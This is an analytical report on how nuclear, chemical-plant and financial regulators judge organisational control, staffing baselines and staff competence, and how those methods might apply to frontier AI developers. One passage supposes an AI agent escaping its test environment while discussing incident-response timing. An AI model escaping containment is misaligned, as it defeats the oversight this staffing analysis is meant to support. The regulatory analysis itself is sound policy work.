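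Management of change was one of the arrangements under trial. A manager who wanted to alter a team filled in a form, staff from Sizewell C and Hinkley Point C screened the forms in a daily call, and a committee decided on the changes that could affect safety. Inspectors watched the committee's third meeting, on 2 March. They saw the assurance team challenge proposals and thought the meeting was effective, though they suggested allowing more time for discussion.

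The main weakness of shadow working is that it tests arrangements only against situations that happen to arise. In the first weeks, Sizewell C staff submitted just five change forms, and the screeners had categorised two of them. The company planned to grow from about 250 people to 450 by the end of the year, and five forms gave little evidence of how the process would cope with that growth. Sizewell C also shared engineers with other nuclear companies under a protocol for deciding whose work came first. ONR noted that nobody had stress-tested the protocol, since the companies had not yet all needed the same people at once.

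The assurance team's authority to stop work also went largely untested. Its advice came in three levels, and the upper two could include an instruction to stop. The company showed inspectors examples from only the lowest level, so they could see that managers listened to routine advice but not whether managers would obey an order to stop. People may also behave better when an inspector is present.

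### Why the specialist report was rated Red

Sizewell C Ltd's investors, at the time EDF's British arm and the Chinese-owned General Nuclear International, owned the project through a holding company, which was Sizewell C Ltd's parent. In December 2021 ONR reviewed the shareholder agreement and found that it gave the holding company control of key safety and security policies. As licensee, Sizewell C Ltd would have been legally responsible for safety on the site but unable to change those policies.

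The holding company had already used its power to block a change to the organisation. Sizewell C Ltd had no employees of its own and relied on people seconded from the EDF group. In April 2021 its board endorsed a plan to employ its workforce directly, but the plan failed at the end of that year when the holding company's board declined to support it. The company that wanted the licence could not decide who would employ its own safety staff.

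In March 2022 the company sent ONR a letter with seven commitments. It promised, among other things, to bring key safety policies under its own control, put its safety director on the board, transfer staff into direct employment and validate its competence records. It could not change the shareholder agreement until the government decided whether to invest. ONR's specialists were content with the letter and saw no governance barrier to a licence if the company kept to its timetable. They still rated the assessment Red and recommended against granting a licence until the agreement had changed.

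The specialist report concluded that the company's organisational capability was not sufficiently developed for it to hold a licence. ONR's public position in July 2022, less than two weeks after that report was signed off, sounded much more favourable. The project report found that the application met "almost all" the regulatory requirements, and that the company had an organisational capability "suitable for licence granting".

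Both documents describe the company's arrangements as adequate for the stage of the project, object to the shareholder agreement, and say that ONR should not grant a licence until the agreement is fixed. The project report adds a second obstacle, that the company did not yet own the land. The documents differ over what counts as organisational capability. The specialists included control over safety policy in it, so the defect in the agreement made the whole capability insufficient. The project report treated the agreement as a separate matter to resolve, so it could call the rest suitable.

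The specialists' wording is the better of the two. Training and staffing can't make up for a company's inability to set its own safety policy, and it is odd to call its organisation suitable until that changes. However, ONR did disclose the problem in its public statement, so anyone who read past the first point would have learned why it had not granted a licence.

The Red rating also shows that ONR let one defect in who controlled the company outweigh adequate findings on nearly all the other topics, rather than averaging the ten.

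### What had changed by 2024

The government invested in November 2022, when an interim shareholder agreement took effect. ONR reviewed the agreement and concluded in February 2023 that key safety and security policies now belonged to the future licensee. ONR's *Organisational capability proportionate reassessment of an application by Sizewell C Limited* (2024) reassessed six topics, concentrating on what had changed. Inspectors observed three senior meetings, including a board meeting, and interviewed directors. They accepted the company's evidence on all seven commitments and recommended a licence.

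By December 2023 the company had 655 full-time-equivalent staff and 323 baseline posts. Staff from EDF's services company, equivalent to 21 full-time people, filled 67 of those posts. ONR had inspected this arrangement and found no significant shortfalls, but thought its controls were not yet robust enough for the next phase of sharing.

The quality team had done less well. Inspectors had judged it adequate in 2022, but staffing problems then disrupted its planned work, including its audits. ONR raised two regulatory issues, which the company resolved before the reassessment ended. The favourable finding had gone out of date in less than two years, even though the company knew ONR would return.

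The company had also not yet kept some of its promises. In 2022 it had said it would transfer key staff into direct employment, but by early 2024 it had transferred only its two managing directors, and it aimed to move the rest of its core safety staff by April 2025. ONR accepted this partly because EDF had no right to cancel the secondments in the meantime. The shareholder agreement was also interim, and ONR had seen only a draft of its replacement, which investors were still negotiating.

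The slow transfer of staff is a good argument for how ONR handled the shareholder agreement in 2022. The same letter contained the promises about staff and about the agreement. If ONR had granted the licence based on that letter, it would have had to rely on investors to give up control after the company already had its licence.

### Fennovoima, and the advantage of copying

Unlike most new applicants, Sizewell C took its reactor design, training courses, role descriptions and many of its procedures from Hinkley Point C, whose owner ONR had already licensed. ONR could therefore concentrate on the differences between the two projects. Copying caused some problems, such as assurance procedures that referred to posts Sizewell C had not yet filled, but correcting a procedure is easier than writing a new one.

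Fennovoima, a Finnish company founded in 2007 to build a single nuclear power station, had never built or run a reactor when it applied for a construction licence in 2015. Its supplier was a subsidiary of Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company, which also owned about a third of the project. STUK, the Finnish nuclear safety regulator, had to assess the organisation as well as the design, and repeatedly found that Fennovoima was not ready. The expected licence date slipped by several years. In May 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Fennovoima cancelled the plant contract, blaming the supplier's delays and the increased risks from the war. It then withdrew its licence application.

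The project never reached construction, so nobody can tell whether STUK's doubts prevented an accident. But the case shows that a regulator can withhold approval for years from a company with plenty of political and commercial backing. It also suggests that Sizewell C is a poor guide to how long an assessment takes when the applicant has to work out for the first time what a capable organisation would look like.

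Like Fennovoima, a frontier developer has no licensed peer whose arrangements it could copy. Unlike Fennovoima, it already does the hazardous work and has years of records and experienced staff. An assessor would therefore have far more evidence of practice to examine, but no agreed organisational model to compare it with.

### Whether this kind of licensing is too slow

The British government's 2025 review of nuclear regulation, led by the economist John Fingleton, concluded that the system had become too complex and too cautious, and that it often put process ahead of results. This was a criticism of the whole system, including planning and environmental rules, rather than of how organisations are assessed, but it can fairly be applied to Sizewell C. Nearly four years passed between application and licence. Inspectors held 51 working-level meetings on just six of the ten topics, with a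 company that had no nuclear material and was not about to start nuclear construction. Some of what they recorded was minor, such as a procedure and a form that used different terms for the same member of the human resources team.

The dates suggest that organisational assessment caused only part of the delay:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2020 | The company applies |
| December 2021 | ONR reviews the shareholder agreement |
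| July 2022 | ONR publishes its assessment and withholds the licence |
| November 2022 | The government invests, and the interim shareholder agreement takes effect |
| February 2023 | ONR accepts the new agreement |
| March 2024 | The company acquires the land |
| May 2024 | ONR grants the licence |
| July 2025 | The government and other investors commit the main funding |

The first assessment took just under two years. The company then waited for investors and for its land, and it received the licence within about six weeks of acquiring the site. The main investment decision came more than a year after the licence, so a faster assessment of the organisation would probably not have brought forward the main construction work.

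The assessment also improved the company. In February 2021 ONR complained that the executive team had no clear, shared understanding of how the business would work. The company responded by starting a project to become an organisation that ONR could license, and it recruited safety, technical and commercial directors. It might have made these changes without the complaint.

The critics still have a point about the order of work. ONR did not review the shareholder agreement until almost 18 months after the application, yet it contained the most serious problem in the organisational assessment. The dates also don't show how much work the assessment created for the applicant. Every meeting takes up the time of people who are supposed to be building a safe organisation, and inspectors noticed that members of the assurance team were overworked because of the licensing timetable.

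### What would carry over to a frontier developer

The interviews and observed meetings would be the easiest to apply to a frontier developer. They need access to people and records, and the developer has plenty of both. An assessor could ask the staff who test models what their training covered, or sit in on a release meeting and see who objects. The developer would have to write some of the other evidence from scratch, starting with a baseline.

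Shadow working would transfer too, but a frontier developer would have to rehearse on a real model, because it is already training and releasing them. Sizewell C could rehearse for a licence because its reactors were many years away. Using a real model would test the developer's arrangements under a real deadline and real commercial pressure, rather than on five change forms. If the developer did badly, though, the regulator would be under great pressure to license the developer anyway, because refusing could shut down services that millions of people use, whereas withholding Sizewell C's licence only delayed work on a building site. The regulator could avoid this problem by making the licence a condition of the next, larger training run, and letting the developer keep offering its existing models while it fixes the faults.

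The biggest obstacle is how quickly the developer changes. Even the shorter reassessment of Sizewell C took months, and the quality team's decline shows that findings can become outdated even in a much slower industry. Before granting a licence, a regulator could assess what changes slowly, such as ownership and the board's authority, but it would need regular data on staffing and training afterwards.

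### Who controls safety policy at a frontier developer

The obvious place for a regulator to start is the developer's ownership. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, xAI is part of SpaceX, and Meta develops its models inside a company whose main business is social media and advertising. In each case, people outside the AI team may control its budget, computing power and launch dates. A safety framework that names a responsible officer in the AI division gives a regulator much less assurance if the parent company can rewrite the framework or replace the officer.

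The evidence exists, since lawyers have to write down who can decide what. A regulator with the power to demand documents could read the shareholder agreements, board rules and delegations of authority, and list who can:

- change the safety framework
- appoint or dismiss the head of safety
- set the safety team's budget and its share of computing power
- overrule a decision to delay a release.

The regulator should then look for an occasion on which the two levels disagreed. At Sizewell C, the failed employment plan was better evidence of who was in charge than any diagram of the company's committees.

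A company can qualify for a licence even if it has a powerful owner. The British government became the majority owner of Sizewell C through the holding company, despite having no nuclear expertise of its own. ONR's *Proportionate reassessment of an application by Sizewell C Limited* (2024) accepts this arrangement as long as the licensee's board is competent and the shareholder agreement leaves it in full control of safety and security. The reassessment compares the arrangement with that of Sellafield Ltd, which a state body owns outright.

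That rule would cause difficulties in AI because some developers have put a body above the company to protect safety, such as the OpenAI Foundation's board committee and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Requiring the operating company to hold all control over safety policy would weaken both. A regulator could instead let an outside body block a release or demand stronger safeguards, but not let it order a release that the licensee considers unsafe or relax the licensee's safety policy.

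The regulator would also have to choose whether to license the developer or its parent company. If it licensed Google DeepMind alone, Alphabet would have to give up control of some decisions about its own products. If it licensed Alphabet, the people with the final say would be legally responsible, but the assessor would have to find out whether Alphabet's directors know enough about frontier models to make good decisions about them.

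## How can a regulator tell whether there are enough people?

In early 2022 Sizewell C had 261 full-time-equivalent staff, 29 short of its plan of 290. Those figures did not show whether 290 was the right number. A plan can be too small, and a company can reach its total by hiring people for the wrong jobs.

A regulator who asks only for a team's total headcount can miss weaknesses in it. The Safety Directors Forum gives an example of a team that has more people than it requires, but only because a policy post that requires one person has four. The safety manager and both senior engineers are close to retirement with nobody lined up to replace them, and another engineer is the only person who can do a particular job.

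To find out whether there are enough people, a regulator has to start with the work that needs doing. British nuclear inspectors compare a company's posts with the tasks that safety requires. A method for chemical plants tests a shift against accident scenarios, and the US nuclear regulator has used simulator trials to judge a reactor crew.

### Deriving a nuclear baseline

A nuclear baseline starts from the safety case. Suppose the safety case for a fuel store relies on someone restarting a failed cooling pump within two hours. That requires someone to notice the alarm and restart the pump, and other people to maintain it, keep the instructions up to date and check contractors' repairs.

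The company groups these tasks into roles and assigns the roles to posts. In ONR's *Function and content of the Nuclear Baseline* (2025), a role is a specific activity or responsibility, and a post is a position on the organisation chart. One person can hold several roles if they have time for all of them and the roles do not conflict, as running an activity and overseeing it would.

ONR expects the baseline to include everyone whose work could affect nuclear safety, from control-room staff to people at headquarters, so a company can't stop at the level of supervisor. The Safety Directors Forum sensibly suggests leaving out caterers. They feed the people who do safety work, but including them would divert attention from more important posts.

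The company then works out how many people each post needs. It applies a utilisation factor, which is the share of working time that remains after leave, training and sickness. With a 40-hour week and a factor of 70%, each person supplies 28 hours. A desk that needs one person round the clock takes 168 hours a week, so the company needs six people to staff it.

The result should describe what the Forum calls the "fully capable organisation", which is larger than the minimum crew needed to shut the plant down or respond to an emergency. A site may have to run with that minimum briefly when things go wrong, but it can't keep doing so.

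Finally, the company compares the number of people it needs with the number it has. If it has too few, ONR expects a credible plan to recruit, move staff, use contractors, or reduce or delay the work. Managers usually like delay least, so inspectors can learn a lot from whether the company has ever chosen it. In its inspection guide, ONR tells inspectors to find out whether the board would delay a programme that the organisation could not support.

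### Whether the baseline justifies anything

If the number of people required matches the number in post on every line of a baseline, an inspector has good reason to suspect that the company copied the required numbers from its staff list.

An established company may justify its number of staff with evidence that it has performed well at that staffing level. The Safety Directors Forum suggests records of workload, overtime and maintenance backlogs. A new company has no such records, so it has to use figures from similar sites, allow for the differences, and work out the rest from first principles.

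ONR thinks a detailed task analysis for every post would be impracticable, so it does not expect one. It puts more weight on indicators that show whether people are keeping up with their work. Since even the nuclear industry's staffing baseline depends partly on judgement, it would be unfair to demand a complete calculation from an AI company.

Inspectors also have to find out whether people have the capacity to do the jobs assigned to them. ONR has its inspectors question the board, managers and the workforce separately. This is useful because a manager may believe that a role takes one day a week when the person doing it spends three.

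### Vulnerability analysis

Once the baseline exists, the company looks for posts or skills whose loss would leave a gap. The most obvious is the singleton, a subject that only one person knows. ONR also expects companies to look for people with conflicting roles, posts held by contractors, and approaching retirements. The Safety Directors Forum adds long-term illness, secondees who might all leave together, and groups of inexperienced staff.

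The company then records what it is doing about each weakness, such as training a successor. Some licensees repeat the exercise every quarter. The Forum suggests that the baseline may be wrong if the same weakness stays open for several quarters.

If a specialism takes years to learn, it can make sense for a company to employ more specialists than its current workload requires, so that it is less vulnerable to losing one. An assessor who looked only for efficiency might think the company was overstaffed and recommend cutting the extra specialists.

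A frontier developer could do a basic vulnerability analysis in a week. It would list its safety tasks, write down who can do each one today, and mark every task that only one person can do. AI specialists may leave at a few weeks' notice, so the company would have to update the list more often than a nuclear site does.

### Decision trees and ladders for chemical plants

Around 2000, HSE noticed that some chemical companies were cutting the teams that operated their plants. It commissioned a method for judging whether the remaining staff could still deal with an emergency. *Assessing the safety of staffing arrangements for process operations* (Brabazon and Conlin, 2001) sets out the method. People in the industry often call it CRR 348, after the report's number.

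Brabazon and Conlin had little evidence from accidents, because investigators rarely named staffing as a cause. They suspected that investigators had often taken crew size as given and blamed the equipment or the operator.

In the method's first part, the physical assessment, a team checks whether the people on duty could detect, diagnose and recover from a particular accident in time. The team chooses scenarios that include the worst consequences and the heaviest workload. It specifies details such as the time of day, the wind direction and where each person is standing, then works through eight decision trees of yes-or-no questions.

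The first question in one decision tree is whether someone is always in the control room. If the operator sometimes leaves, the team compares the longest absence with the shortest time in which an accident could become unrecoverable. The team then checks how an alarm would reach the operator, whether the device that carries it could fail, and whether there is a backup. An arrangement without adequate answers to these questions fails the assessment.

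*Assessing the Safety of Process Operation Staffing Arrangements* (Conlin and Brabazon, 2001) describes a trial at a site that stored toxic gas. One operator per shift watched the control room, worked on the plant and loaded tankers a few minutes up the road. The team tested the staffing against two scenarios, a gas leak at night and a pipe broken by a contractor during the day. The staffing failed in both scenarios, each of which had happened at the site within the previous two years.

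Most of the suggested remedies were equipment, such as an emergency stop button in the control room and an alarm that would alert security if the operator didn't respond within 30 seconds. A company that fails the assessment therefore doesn't always have to hire people. The method shows when there are too few people for the current arrangements, but it doesn't calculate the right number.

The second part has eleven ladders, which rate matters such as fatigue, training, teamwork and willingness to shut the plant down. Each ladder runs from poor practice at the bottom to best practice at the top, and a site cannot be rated above a rung that it only partly meets. On the training ladder, for example, a site might run excellent simulator exercises but give new operators only an informal briefing. It would be rated one rung from the bottom, because formal training for new operators is on a lower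 rung than the exercises.

The method has no overall score. Some people at an industry seminar wanted one, but Brabazon and Conlin refused because good results in one area could hide bad results in another. They were right, for the same reason that ONR was right not to average its findings at Sizewell C.

They also judged the method resistant to manipulation, but there was little evidence for this. The early trials covered only a few scenarios, and people at the seminar disagreed about where to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable on some ladders. A company could also choose easy scenarios, so a regulator using the method should pick at least some of them itself.

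HSE's *Human factors* page on staffing levels still lists the report as essential guidance for assessing staffing before and after a change. Using the method, a company assesses its present arrangements, then the proposed ones, and revises the plan until the proposed arrangements rate at least as well as the present ones.

The method would suit a frontier developer well, because it is quick and doesn't need a complete baseline. Brabazon and Conlin allowed about 45 minutes for each scenario and an hour for each ladder. An assessor could take OpenAI's incident of 20 September, which staff needed two and a half hours to stop, and ask what would have happened if the person on duty had missed the alert.

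The difficult question in the tree is how long the team has before the situation becomes unrecoverable. A chemical engineer can estimate how fast a gas cloud will reach the road, but nobody has a comparable figure for an AI agent that has escaped its test environment, so two and a half hours might be soon enough or far too late. The developer would have to choose a time limit and defend it.

### NuScale's control-room crew

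A 1983 rule from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) fixed the number of licensed operators for each reactor. NuScale, an American company, later designed a plant in which one control room would run up to 12 small reactors. The rule's numbers didn't suit this design, so NuScale had to justify its own crew size.

NuScale started with task analysis, which means breaking each job into steps and working out what information and actions each step requires. It then tested its proposed crew in a simulator. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reports that the company first tried to show that six operators could run all 12 reactors. NuScale wrote three scenarios around the events with the heaviest workload, the greatest potential effect on safety and the highest risk.

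NRC staff decided that they needed to audit the test procedures, the scenarios and the simulator rather than simply accept the results. The audit plan (NRC, 2016) included reviewing the simulator's known faults and checking that the scenarios were demanding enough. Without the second check, the tests might have shown only that six people could cope with easy scenarios.

After reviewing the first trials, NuScale ran another study with a three-person crew of two senior operators and one reactor operator. It also wanted to drop the shift technical advisor, an engineer who helps the crew assess an accident. It argued that the control room had better displays, the design relied less on human action, and senior operators were now better qualified.

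The NRC examined the data from the new trials and approved the crew of three without the advisor (*Safety Evaluation for NuScale Topical Report*). Outsiders can't fully check how well the crews performed, because NuScale (2020) asked the NRC to withhold the proprietary version of the test report.

Under the staffing rules that NuScale proposed, a senior operator must be in the control room whenever any reactor contains fuel, and a second licensed person must be at the controls. That leaves only one member of the new crew free for other work.

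Earlier experiments give some support for a small crew. Brabazon and Conlin describe simulator studies in Finland and Norway in which an extra operator helped crews using conventional controls but made little difference to crews using highly computerised ones. However, the computerised controls increased workload, especially in smaller crews. NuScale was therefore right to test its crew instead of assuming that automation would make the work easier.

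An extra engineer may be most useful in events that nobody has thought of, which a simulator trial can't test. The NRC's newer guidance lets applicants propose their own crew numbers, but requires them to explain how operators will get engineering help in a situation that their procedures and training don't cover.

A frontier developer could run a similar trial without building a simulator, by staging an incident for the team on duty. The regulator would choose the scenario and the date, and watch who responded and what other work stopped. A drill could take a day, compared with years for NuScale's review. The result would become outdated when the team or its tools changed, so the regulator would need to repeat the drill, perhaps before each major release.

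### Warning signs

Trials and scenarios show how a team copes on a particular occasion. At other times, inspectors look for signs that the team is falling behind. The table lists signs from ONR and the Safety Directors Forum alongside possible explanations.

| Warning sign | What may be wrong | What else might explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Sustained overtime | There are too few people for the work | A single unusual deadline |
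| A growing backlog | Work arrives faster than staff can finish it | Missing parts or equipment |
| Posts that stay vacant for months | The company won't pay enough, or isn't trying | A national shortage of the skill |
| Safety improvements without money or staff | Managers have agreed to work that they don't intend to fund | A budget decision is due soon |
| Staff cuts with no matching cut in work | The remaining staff have absorbed the extra tasks | Better tools have removed some tasks |
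| People holding several roles | The company has covered posts only on paper | A short handover between two people |
| Missed training | Nobody has time to attend | The trainer cancelled the course |

Overtime and reliance on single experts were among the signs that worried inspectors at British Energy in 1999.

A regulator needs more than one measure to tell whether there are enough people. A team can clear its backlog by doing each review badly, so ONR suggests measuring the quality of work as well as backlogs and hours.

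Frontier developers probably already have most of this information in their calendars, staff records and task-tracking software. But some thresholds would need changing. For example, the Forum counts people with less than one or two years in their role, which could include most of the staff at a young, fast-growing company.

### A worked staffing calculation

In an invented example, a developer releases a model every four weeks and has a safety team of 20. Each person works 160 hours in that time. At a utilisation factor of 70%, 112 of those hours are available for the team's tasks.

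Before each release, the team runs 12 kinds of test that take 100 hours each. It keeps one person on shift at all times to monitor the company's models. The team also expects one incident per release, and expects each incident to take 240 hours to investigate and fix.

| Hours over four weeks | Normal | One expert absent, two incidents |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pre-release testing | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Monitoring | 672 | 672 |
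| Incident response | 240 | 480 |
| **Total needed** | **2,112** | **2,352** |
| **Total available** | **2,240** | **2,128** |
| **Margin** | **+128** | **−224** |

In a normal month the team has just enough people, with about 6% to spare. With one person away and a second incident, it is 224 hours short. Covering that would take about three hours of overtime a week from each of the other 19 people, which sounds manageable.

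The monthly total doesn't show two bigger problems. Suppose the absent person is the only one who can test whether the model would help someone make a biological weapon. That test needs 100 hours of her time, and none of those hours are now available. Hiring two more people would make up the 224 hours, but the test still wouldn't get done unless one of them had the same expertise.

The other problem is timing. If both incidents need all their hours in the same week, incident response and monitoring take 648 hours. The 19 people have 532 hours between them, so they are 116 hours short even if they do no testing. If the release is due at the end of that week, the developer has to postpone it, skip tests, or find qualified help quickly.

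An assessor should ask what happened the last time the team had too few people to finish testing before a planned release. If the company has never postponed a release for lack of staff, it may always have had enough people, or it may have skipped tests.

### What could stand in for a safety case

The weakest figure in the example is the 1,200 hours for testing. A regulator can use the arithmetic to check whether the team has time to run 12 tests, but not whether 12 tests are enough.

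At a nuclear site, the safety case helps a regulator judge whether there are enough people because it states what they must do to keep the hazard under control. A frontier developer has no settled equivalent, which is the main obstacle to using a staffing baseline in AI. A regulator could demand a baseline, but the developer would not know how to justify some of the numbers in it.

Safety frameworks can help a regulator estimate how many people a developer needs, because every promise in them creates work. For example, Anthropic needs people to gather the evidence for its Risk Reports, write them and review them. The reports also describe safeguards, and for each one an assessor can ask who keeps it working, who would notice if it failed, and how long those jobs take.

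This would produce a useful list of tasks, but if a Risk Report overlooks a threat, the baseline will include nobody to deal with it. A company could also reduce the staff it appears to need by promising less. To prevent this, a regulator could set some of the tasks itself, such as investigating every serious incident.

The developer's recent history is the best available evidence of how many hours testing needs. An assessor could take the last three releases and ask how long each test took, which tests the team shortened or dropped, and which serious faults appeared only after release. If longer tests would probably have caught several of those faults, the developer allowed too few hours for testing. A record without such faults would be weaker evidence that the hours were sufficient, because some faults may not have been found yet.

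A developer would also have to update its baseline as its models change. Under ONR's approach, organisations that are changing quickly, such as those building new plants, can use a series of baselines, one for each phase of work, with a check before each phase that the right people are in place. A developer could set a new baseline and make the same check before each larger training run. It would still need to update its list of names and vacancies between runs.

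### Counting work done by AI agents

A developer might object that AI agents now do much of the testing, so the table overstates the number of people the developer needs. This is a reasonable point, and a baseline should account for it by counting the human work that remains. The number of agents is irrelevant, since a company can start a thousand of them in a minute.

Suppose agents take over 720 of the 1,200 testing hours, and people spend 180 hours checking the results. The human work falls by 540 hours, so the shortage of 224 hours in the bad month becomes a surplus of 316. The saving is real only if 180 hours is enough for a proper check and the people checking can supervise such work. If only the absent biologist can check the biology results, there is still nobody to sign off that test.

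The surplus also disappears if the agents stop working. If one of the two incidents involves the model that runs them, and the company has to switch it off for the month, people must do all 1,200 hours of testing themselves and the team is 224 hours short again. The same fault creates extra work and removes the agents' help, whereas a human colleague's illness would be unrelated to the incident.

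The baseline should therefore record, for each task an agent does, who checks the result, how long the check takes, and who would do the task if the agent were unavailable. The decision trees for chemical plants already include questions about whether a device can fail and what the backup is. The Energy Institute's *Safe Staffing Arrangements* (2004), a user guide to the method, adds a ladder for automated plant, which a regulator could adapt.

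NuScale, a nuclear reactor designer, had to show that a small crew could run its plant with the automation it proposed. A regulator could ask an AI developer for the same kind of evidence from a drill, and then repeat the drill with the AI agents switched off.

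## How can a regulator tell whether the people are competent?

A safety team can have someone on every shift and still miss a dangerous fault because nobody on the team knows what to look for. Regulators in nuclear power and finance therefore also check what people can do, mostly using the four methods in this table.

| Method | What it measures | Who judges | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
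| Role profiles and records | Whether each person meets a written standard for the role | The company, with the regulator sampling its work | Write an easy profile, or waive the hard parts |
| Examination | Knowledge, and skill in a simulator | The regulator, although companies may write the papers | Teach to the paper, or leak it |
| Vetting of senior people | Honesty, track record and understanding of the job | The regulator for top posts, the company for others | Coach the candidate, or leave the real decision-maker off the list |
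| Drills | How a team performs on the day | Observers from the company or the regulator | Rehearse the scenario, or put the best shift on duty |

AI safety has no settled syllabus or professional qualification, so a regulator would struggle to copy some of these methods directly. A newer kind of test, in which a team has to find a fault that someone has planted in a model, needs neither.

### Role profiles and records

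Licence Condition 12 requires a UK nuclear licensee to ensure that only suitably qualified and experienced persons carry out duties that may affect safety. According to ONR's *Licence Condition 12*, a guide for inspectors, the licensee has to show that each person in a role on its nuclear baseline has the competences the role requires.

People who control or supervise the most safety-critical operations also need a formal appointment as a "duly authorised person". ONR can end an appointment by telling the licensee that it considers the person unfit.

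Otherwise, ONR leaves judgements about individuals to the company and looks at how the company makes them, according to ONR's *Training and Assuring Personnel Competence* (2022). Regulators in some other countries assess licensees' staff directly. The company's method should be valid (it predicts how someone will do the real job), as objective as possible, and reliable (a repeat would give the same result). A written exam can show whether a trainee understands heat transfer, but it is a poor test of whether she can operate a remote manipulator arm.

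A person can also be competent for only part of a role. A company might let an instrument engineer work on most of a plant's instruments, but not on the reactor's protection circuits until someone has confirmed that he can do so safely.

Inspectors check whether the training and assessments in a person's record are still in date. They can also walk round the plant with her, ask her to explain her job, and compare her answer with the written profile. This is a good test of both the person and the profile. If she spends half her week on something the profile doesn't mention, the company has assessed her for the wrong job.

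The weakness is that the company writes the profile, trains and assesses the person, and keeps the record. It could write a profile to fit whoever already has the post. It can also waive part of the training, which is reasonable for an experienced recruit. ONR wants few waivers and expects anyone who gets one to pass the same assessment or an equivalent. An inspector could check whether waivers become more common just before a deadline. Records can also be wrong without dishonesty, as with the unreliable training data at Sizewell C.

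Assessing people one at a time can miss a gap they share. ONR warns about "fault lines" that appear when several people have similar shortfalls. If four engineers are each slightly weak on the same subject, all four might pass their assessments, and the company would have nobody who is good at it.

A frontier developer could write role profiles for its safety staff within weeks, but it would have trouble deciding what to require. A doctorate in machine learning would be an easy requirement to check, but it might exclude some of the best testers. It would be better to base the standard on how well people do the work. For example, a new tester could repeat an evaluation from an earlier release to see whether she finds the mistakes that experienced colleagues found in it.

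These assessments would go out of date quickly. ONR expects a company to reassess people more often when a task is important, rarely done or likely to change. By that standard, a tester whose tools change every few months needs reassessing about as often.

### Examination by the regulator

The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, licenses each reactor operator individually. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Operator Licensing Examination Process* (2024) describes the examination. After finishing the plant's own training, an applicant answers 75 multiple-choice questions and then takes an operating test, which consists of a walk round the plant with an examiner and a session in its simulator. Senior operators answer 25 more questions and take a harder operating test.

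The pass mark for the written exam is 80%, according to NRC's *Examination Schedule and Results*, and senior operators must also score 70% on their additional questions. Candidates cannot offset a poor operating test with a high written score.

Most applicants pass the operator licensing exam. The NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Performance Trends between Fiscal Years 2013 and 2022* reports that 6,769 applicants had passed since 2007 and 449 had failed, not counting retakes. Of those who failed, 345 failed the written paper and 104 the operating test. In the ten years to 2022, about 98% to 100% of applicants for the ordinary operator's licence passed the operating test each year.

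A failure rate of about 6% could mean that the examination is easy, or that the plants send only people who are ready, since they have to certify each applicant's training and experience first. To find out which, a regulator would need to know how many trainees the plants dropped before the examination.

The plants also write most of the exam papers. Between 2013 and 2022 they wrote 389 and the NRC wrote 35. The NRC has to approve any it doesn't write. The rule that allowed this, published in the Federal Register (1999), kept the NRC's own examiners in charge of the simulator and walk-round tests. This division of work is sensible because the plant's staff know the plant best and the regulator runs the tests that are hardest to fake.

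Letting plants write the licensing examinations creates a security problem, because more people see the questions, and for longer. The NRC raised this in *Integrity of Operator Licensing Examinations*, a notice to the industry. People who know the questions now sign an agreement not to teach, assess or coach the applicants until the examination is over. If they break the agreement, the NRC may cancel the examination or take action against them or their employer.

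Exam questions can also be flawed. Until 2021, applicants took a separate examination on fundamentals such as reactor physics. The NRC then replaced it with a few questions in each plant's own exam. The NRC's *NUREG-1021 Revision 12 Effectiveness Review* (2024) found flaws in 9 of the 96 fundamentals questions it audited. One flawed question, taken from the old question bank, was about a thermocouple, a type of temperature sensor. It assumed a simpler circuit than the one at the plant, so the plant's thermocouples would have behaved differently from the one in the question.

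Dropping the separate examination had no visible effect at first. People who had taken it averaged 88% on the new fundamentals questions, compared with 86% for those who hadn't, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Examiners make mistakes too, so a right to appeal is a useful protection, particularly in a field where the examiners might know less than the people they examine. In 2014 a licensing board overturned the NRC staff's refusal to grant a senior operator's licence to an applicant from the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The NRC then reviewed its procedures, and the review team recommended 23 improvements.

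Nuclear reactor operators must keep passing a written exam and an operating test to stay qualified. The plants run these requalification programmes and the NRC inspects them. Even so, in December 2022 licensed operators starting up a reactor pulled the control rods out too far, and its power rose faster than a set limit allowed. The NRC linked the mistake to basic reactor physics, which the licensing exam covers.

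A newer US rule is closer to the British approach. It requires the company to run its own examination programme, which must be "valid and reliable" and which the Commission must approve before use (eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations).

A multiple-choice exam would be a poor test of AI safety staff. The NRC can draw its questions from a catalogue of what reactor operators need to know, because the physics doesn't change and plants change slowly. No such catalogue exists for testing AI models, and anyone who wrote one today would have to rewrite much of it next year. A regulator could still divide the work as the NRC does, by letting developers help prepare a practical test that the regulator then runs.

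### Vetting named senior people

Britain introduced the Senior Managers and Certification Regime in 2016, in response to the financial crisis. Two regulators run it. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how financial firms behave. A firm needs regulatory approval before appointing someone to a designated senior role. The regulators consider the candidate's honesty, competence and record, and may interview her.

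A statement of responsibilities sets out what each senior manager is accountable for. Below that level, the firm itself certifies every year that staff who could cause significant harm are fit for their jobs.

The regime does more to establish who is responsible than to measure skill. A manager who has signed a clear statement of responsibilities can't easily claim after a failure that it was somebody else's job. At a frontier developer, the statement could name the person who must refuse a release if testing is incomplete. A regulator could then interview that person and ask which test results would make them refuse, and what they would do if the chief executive disagreed.

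A candidate can prepare for those questions, and she can easily promise courage in an interview. The regulator would get better evidence by asking her about a decision she has already made and checking her account with people who were there.

There is little hard evidence on how well the regime works. The PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026) describes it as "widely regarded" as having made firms safer and sounder, but this is a report of opinion, and the PRA is one of the bodies that runs the regime. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) concludes that several of the legal requirements create work without improving governance or conduct. The Treasury's consultation drew 58 responses, many of them from firms that would save money if the regime shrank. Neither view is based on comparing the decisions of approved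 managers with those of the people the regulators would have kept out.

The firms' complaints about certificates are still convincing. Large firms carry out thousands of assessments a year, and several respondents said the certificate had become a formality. A company can easily reissue a certificate every year without learning anything new about the person.

The government now plans to halve the burden of the regime. Under the reforms announced in April 2026, it intends to:

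- remove the certification rules, including the annual renewal, from the law and let the regulators write lighter ones
- let firms appoint some senior managers by notifying the regulator, without waiting for approval
- repeal the detailed legal provisions on statements of responsibilities, again leaving the regulators to set their own.

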